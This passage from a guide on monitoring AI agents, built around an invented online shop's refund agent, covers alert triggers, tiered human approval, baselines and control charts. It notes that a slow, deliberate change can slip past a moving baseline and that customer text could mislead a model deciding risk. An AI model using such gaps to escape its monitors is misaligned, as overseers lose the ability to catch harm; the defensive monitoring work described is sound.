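A false alarm costs more when it stops the agent than when it sends a message, so a trigger that stops work needs stronger evidence. AWS makes a similar distinction between warnings, which start a review, and critical alerts, which require action. The shop chooses these responses:

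| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Low daily pass rate | A person reads the failed runs that day |
| Low weekly pass rate | The team compares the decline with recent releases and checks the judge |
| Many guardrail firings | A person reads the blocked actions |
| Many expensive runs | A program checks for loops and changes of price, model or settings |
| An attempt to send money to an account that did not pay for the order | The run stops at once and security staff investigate |

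The last trigger needs no baseline. For severe security anomalies, AWS recommends cutting the agent off automatically. The system saves the agent's memory and unfinished work, revokes its access, and then signals dependent workflows to switch to a fallback. If the system stopped the agent without revoking access, someone could restart it with the same permissions. The shop would not use this response for a low pass rate, because a false alarm would halt all refunds.

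Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent is less disruptive. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* makes automatic rollback the default when quality falls below a threshold after a release. If the old version worked well, a false alarm only delays the new one, so the shop can accept more false alarms in the days after a release.

### What protects customers in the meantime

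The two weeks of recording and two weeks of silent testing leave customers without statistical alarms for a month. Meanwhile, the shop relies on human approval, narrow permissions and fixed rules.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody answers, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For the shop, the safe default is to leave the refund unpaid and tell the customer it is pending.

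AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* classes financial transactions as higher-risk operations that need stricter approval. AWS also warns that people who must review every action start to approve without thinking. These two points conflict for a refund agent, because nearly every successful run moves money. The shop compromises by having staff approve refunds between €50 and €200, about 60 a day. Its guardrail already blocks anything larger.

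AWS advises against letting a language model alone decide which requests are high-risk, because a request could contain text that misleads the model. The shop's rule compares the amount with €50, so nothing a customer writes can change the result.

For smaller refunds, the agent's account can return money only to the original payment method, only once per order, and never more than the order's price. The shop also caps the daily total, because 540 wrong refunds of up to €50 could still cost €27,000 in a day.

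The approvals affect the baseline because a refund that waits two hours for staff would look like a slow run. The team therefore measures waiting time separately. The staff's decisions are also useful as labels, but only for larger refunds.

After the recording period, the shop can use these decisions to consider how much supervision it needs. Suppose staff approved all 840 refunds they reviewed in the first two weeks. Even if they noticed every mistake, the true share of bad refunds could still be as high as 0.36%, or about one every five days. Staff may also have missed some. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Before raising the limit from €50 to €100, the shop could mix some deliberately wrong refunds into the queue and count how many of them staff catch.

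AWS treats any increase in an agent's autonomy as a high-risk change. It recommends running automated tests first, then getting approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

### Faults already present in the baseline

A baseline records what is usual, which may include mistakes. If the refund agent has always failed to return delivery charges, either those failures are part of the normal 8% or the judge has been passing them, so an alarm based on change will never report them.

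The labelled sample is the main protection against this. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Staff still have to recognise the fault when they read the run. The shop should also set a minimum acceptable pass rate that does not depend on the baseline. If it needs 95% of refunds to be right, an agent that steadily achieves 92% needs repair, even though no trigger will fire.

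A known incident during the recording weeks is easier to deal with, because AWS lets customers exclude chosen periods, such as a deployment, from the data CloudWatch learns from. The team should exclude a day only if it knows what went wrong. If it removed days just because their numbers looked bad, the remaining days would vary too little, and the limits would be too narrow.

### Workflows with too few runs

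AWS gives its advice in weeks, but the precision of a baseline also depends on the number of runs. A workflow that runs ten times a day produces only 140 runs in two weeks. At a trigger rate of 1.5%, a guardrail would fire about twice in that period, which is too few times to estimate a normal rate.

At this size, the team can check much more of the work. If the judge scores all ten runs each day, the limit for a week's sample of 70 is about 82% when the normal pass rate is 92%. That is about as sensitive as the shop's daily check, but it takes a week. A person can also read every blocked action, so the team doesn't need an alarm on the number of firings.

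The team could combine several small workflows, as long as they behave alike. If it combined refunds with password resets, a change in the mix could move the average even when both were performing normally. For a job that runs only a few times a month, approving each important action probably takes less work than building a monitor.

### Weekly and seasonal cycles

Two weeks contain two Mondays. If customers return more goods after the weekend, the shop may have 900 runs on Mondays and 480 on Sundays. At the normal rate of 1.5%, guardrails would fire about 13 or 14 times on a Monday, and the fixed trigger of 18 would raise false alarms on many of them. A limit that depends on the number of runs avoids this:

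trigger for n runs = 0.015 × n + 3 × √(n × 0.015 × 0.985)

For 900 runs, this gives a trigger of 25. It corrects for the volume of requests but not for a change in their mix. If Monday's requests are also harder, the team has to compare Mondays with other Mondays. Four weeks include only four Mondays, so the team can estimate the average for each weekday separately and use the remaining variation from all days to set the width of the limits.

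A baseline recorded over two to four weeks will usually miss Christmas. Before a season it expects to be unusual, the shop can use last year's returns to predict the volume, have the judge score more runs and treat alarms as reasons to investigate. It should keep the alarms on, because a rush of unfamiliar requests may also cause real mistakes. The shop also has to decide when to update the baseline to reflect slower changes. AWS advises doing so regularly.

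### How well the evidence supports the advice

AWS and Google Cloud sell the services they recommend, and their guidance includes no measurements of false alarms or misses. AWS says two to four weeks is "usually enough" but gives no data. The calculations above support the general range for daily metrics, and the experiments with drift detectors show how a threshold that ignores sample size can fail. Neither shows that teams that follow the whole procedure catch more problems.

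Published evidence of that kind is scarce. Most of the approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues review have no formal evaluation. Another 24 sources report tests on stored data or in controlled settings. Nine evaluate monitoring in live production, and eight of those are academic publications.

The evidence is weakest for the newest systems, generative AI, which include agents. Of the review's 50 sources on generative AI, 33 are websites for tools. Some of the companies behind these tools report thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs, but those figures only show that people use a product, not how many of its alarms are correct.

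Nineteen sources in the review partly address badly set alert thresholds, for example by using thresholds that adapt to recent data. Naveed and colleagues still list three open problems: reducing repeated and false alarms, balancing sensitivity against false alarms in a principled way, and combining alerts from the same failure. They conclude that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often means more investigation without a better response.

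They propose setting thresholds from historical data only after checking that the model, the data and the season still match current conditions. They also want teams to learn from the alerts that staff confirm or dismiss, and to examine a sample of runs that raised no alert, since dismissed alerts reveal only false alarms. The shop could have staff read ten unflagged runs a week, but if 1% of those runs were bad, they would find only about five a year.

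## Fixed or moving baselines: control charts for groups of agents

The shop's baseline describes a few weeks of refund runs. Six months later, the agent may be running on a new model, and customers may be returning different products. Monitors that still use the old baseline will flag these changes as faults. But if the team keeps replacing the baseline with recent data, a real decline can come to count as normal. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing, and its users face the same choice.

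### How a control chart works

A control chart plots one measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. The team chooses a reference window, a period when the process was working normally, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of its values. A new value raises an alarm if it falls outside these limits:

limits = mean ± k × standard deviation

The usual choice for k is 3. If values follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them fall outside the limits even when nothing has changed, according to NIST's page *What are Control Charts?* For a value checked daily, that is about one false alarm a year.

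Suppose guardrails in the invented shop fired on 8, 10, 9, 7 and 11 runs on five days. The mean is 9. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4, which sum to 10. Dividing by four (one less than the number of values) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.6. With k = 3, the limits are about 4.3 and 13.7, so a day with 14 such runs raises an alarm and a day with 13 does not.

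Five values are too few for real use, because the standard deviation could easily be wrong. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formula for the false-alarm rate with a reference window of w values:

false-alarm rate = P(|t| > k × √(w / (w + 1)))

Here t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but produces more extreme values when w is small. With k = 3, the formula gives:

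| Values in the reference window | Ordinary values outside the limits | False alarms a year, checked daily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 19 |
| 7 | 3.1% | 11 |
| 14 | 1.2% | 4 or 5 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 3 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 1 |

NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide for health service staff, asks for at least 20 values for a chart of individual measurements.

A change inside the reference window can widen the limits so much that the chart misses it. If guardrails fired 9 times a day in one week and 19 times a day in the next, the standard deviation over both weeks would be about 5. The upper limit would be near 30, so the chart would not flag the jump. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) therefore recommends estimating the spread from the average change between consecutive values. A single jump affects only one of those changes, so the limits stay narrower.

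### Five agents that learn from one another

Helm and colleagues used control charts to monitor a simulated group of five GPT-4o-mini agents. The agents used their own databases to answer 50 questions. Forty questions had fixed answers, and ten, such as "What is the weather today?", had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions and could learn the rest only by asking the others. At each step, each agent chose another, asked it five questions and stored the useful replies.

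The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. When they did not replace answers they already had, their accuracy on the ten changing questions soon fell to about 20%. Accuracy stayed much higher when they updated their answers and favored recent ones.

A control chart plots one number per step, but the group produced a set of answers at each step. Helm and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding and measured how far apart the answers were, both between agents and between steps. They used these distances to place each step on a line, with steps close together if the group answered similarly and far apart if it answered differently. The chart plots that position, which moves whenever the group's answers change, whether they get better or worse.

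When Helm and colleagues set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300, the position drifted below the lower limit as the agents kept learning, and the chart raised repeated alarms. When they instead recalculated the limits at every step from the latest 200 steps, the position stayed mostly within them. They conclude that agents in a changing environment need a moving baseline.

That conclusion depends partly on what the chart measures. The correct answers to ten questions kept changing, so even a group that always answered correctly would have moved along the line. A chart of the share of correct answers might have stayed within fixed limits, but Helm and colleagues did not test one. Using one in live work would also require knowing the correct answers.

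The comparison also covers only one group of five agents, built on an older model, that just looked up answers and passed them on. When fitting the charts, Helm and colleagues calculated all the positions together, so the position at step 350 depended partly on answers from later steps, which a live monitor would not have.

For live use, they suggest fixing the scale with an early reference period and adding new steps to it. The limits could still move, but the scale would rest on a fixed baseline, so any problem in the reference period would affect every later reading.

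### How a moving baseline absorbs a decline

A moving baseline can reveal a sudden, lasting shift only while it still contains data from before the shift. Helm and colleagues prove this for independent values that all shift by the same amount. Once the whole baseline comes from after the shift, the alarm rate returns to its normal level.

Suppose the invented shop's judge scores 420 runs a week, and the weekly pass rate suddenly falls from 92% to 86% and stays there. A fixed monitor raises an alarm at 369 passes or fewer, the limit set from the original baseline. A moving monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds three standard errors.

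| Week after the fall | Gap from the moving baseline | Chance of an alarm, moving baseline | Chance of an alarm, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 points | 80% | 88% |
| Second | 4.5 points | 44% | 88% |
| Third | 3 points | 12% | 88% |
| Fourth | 1.5 points | 2% | 88% |
| Fifth | 0 points | Under 1% | 88% |

The moving monitor will probably raise alarms in the first two weeks. If nobody acts on them, the alarms soon stop, and the team might conclude that the agent has recovered.

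A slow decline may never raise an alarm. Suppose the shop adds new products every week, and the agent's instructions don't cover their return conditions. The pass rate falls by 0.2 points a week. The data in a four-week moving baseline are on average 2.5 weeks old, so:

gap = weekly decline × average age of the baseline = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points

The gap stays at half a point however long the decline continues, but an alarm requires a gap of at least 4.4 points. After a year, the pass rate has fallen from 92% to 81.6%, but the moving monitor has had only about a 20% chance of raising any alarm, and that alarm would have come mostly from chance variation. The fixed monitor would probably have raised an alarm by week 13, when the pass rate was 89.4%, and almost certainly by week 20.

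Helm and colleagues also show that a deliberate change can go undetected against a moving baseline if it is slow enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change.

The conjecture is unproved. A team can ease the trade-off with human labels, which measure whether a change made the work worse. But 50 labelled runs a week give a standard error of about four points, so the team would need months of labels to detect a decline of 0.2 points a week.

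### Four ways to keep a baseline useful

| Practice | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Update the baseline every week or month | Sudden changes | Slow declines |
| Keep a fixed baseline beside the moving one | Sudden changes and slow declines | Declines too small for either limit; it also flags harmless changes |
| Re-run an unchanged test set | Changes in the agent | Failures on new kinds of request |
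| Reset only after a known change | Slow declines without a known cause | Faults that arrive with the known change |

AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that a team still changes often, and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal, but this happens only if the metric moves far from its original level and stays there.

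AWS also recommends anomaly detection to catch gradual drift, but a baseline that adapts quickly can adjust to the drift and fail to flag it. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* describes a setting for fast, normal or slow adaptation in CloudWatch, and warns that faster adaptation is more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. It does not state how many days each speed takes. In a separate example, AWS calculates limits from the previous 60 minutes of data, so a lasting change would become normal within about an hour.

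A short window also contains few values, which leads to more false alarms. Hourly figures would provide more values, but neighbouring hours are often similar, so these figures would add less information than the same number of independent values.

A team can keep both a fixed and a moving baseline instead of choosing one. Fiddler's monitoring software, for example, lets customers attach several baselines of both kinds to one model. If comparisons with both baselines raise an alarm, the change was probably sudden. If only the comparison with the fixed baseline does, the metric has probably moved slowly, or an older change has already entered the moving baseline. Someone then has to find out whether the change is harmful.

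A team can also use older data for its moving baseline. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lets customers leave a gap between the reference data and the recent data. If the shop left a 13-week gap between its four-week baseline and the recent data, the slow decline would produce a difference of 3.1 points instead of 0.5. But after a legitimate change, the monitor could keep raising alarms for up to 17 weeks.

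The drift-detection survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists growing windows alongside fixed and sliding ones. A growing window keeps all the old data and adds the new, so old data loses influence more slowly than in a sliding window, but a long decline still lowers its average.

The shop could keep 400 old refund requests with known correct outcomes and run them every month on a test copy of the agent, so that changes in customers' requests don't affect the comparison. If two monthly runs disagree on 8% of the requests, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a fall of four points would stand out. The test copy should not save what it learns, or later runs might benefit from earlier ones.

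This test would miss the invented slow decline, because the old requests do not include the new products. Its steady score would still help the team, since it would suggest that the requests had changed rather than the agent. The team also needs to update the correct outcomes when the rules change. If Helm and colleagues had graded their agents against the original answers to the ten changing questions, the agents that kept learning would have scored lower.

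### When to reset a baseline

Resetting a baseline only after a known change prevents a slow, unexplained decline from becoming part of the baseline. NHS England and NHS Improvement advise staff to recalculate limits only if a shift in the data is statistically significant, they can trace it to a real change in the process, and it has lasted for enough data points. HFMA's *The SPC advantage*, an article for health service finance staff, suggests a run of at least 12 points.

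Waiting too long to reset the baseline can hide a later decline. Suppose a new model raises the shop's pass rate from 92% to 96%, and months later it falls to 91%. The original weekly limit, about 88%, would trigger an alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the team had reset the baseline at 96%, the limit would be about 93% and would trigger an alarm in over 90% of weeks.

Resetting the limits too soon causes false alarms. To demonstrate this, NHS England and NHS Improvement rolled a die 15 times, then 12 more times, adding 20 to each of the last 12 results to imitate a real improvement. When they recalculated the limits from only the first four higher results, the chart flagged three later results, although the process had not changed again.

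A known change can also introduce a fault. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, staff knew the date and the cause. If they had recorded a new quality baseline, the lower quality that users complained about would have counted as normal. A team should compare the work before and after a release, and reset the baseline only if the new level is acceptable. Until the team has enough data for new limits, it can keep the old ones and check more runs by hand.

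Repeatedly resetting the baseline can hide a series of small losses. If each of five releases lowers the pass rate by one point, no single loss stands out against a weekly standard error of 1.3 points, but together they take the agent from 92% to 87%. The shop should keep the original baseline after each reset and compare current work with it every few months. Over a four-week sample of 1,680 scored runs, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a total loss of five points would be easy to see.
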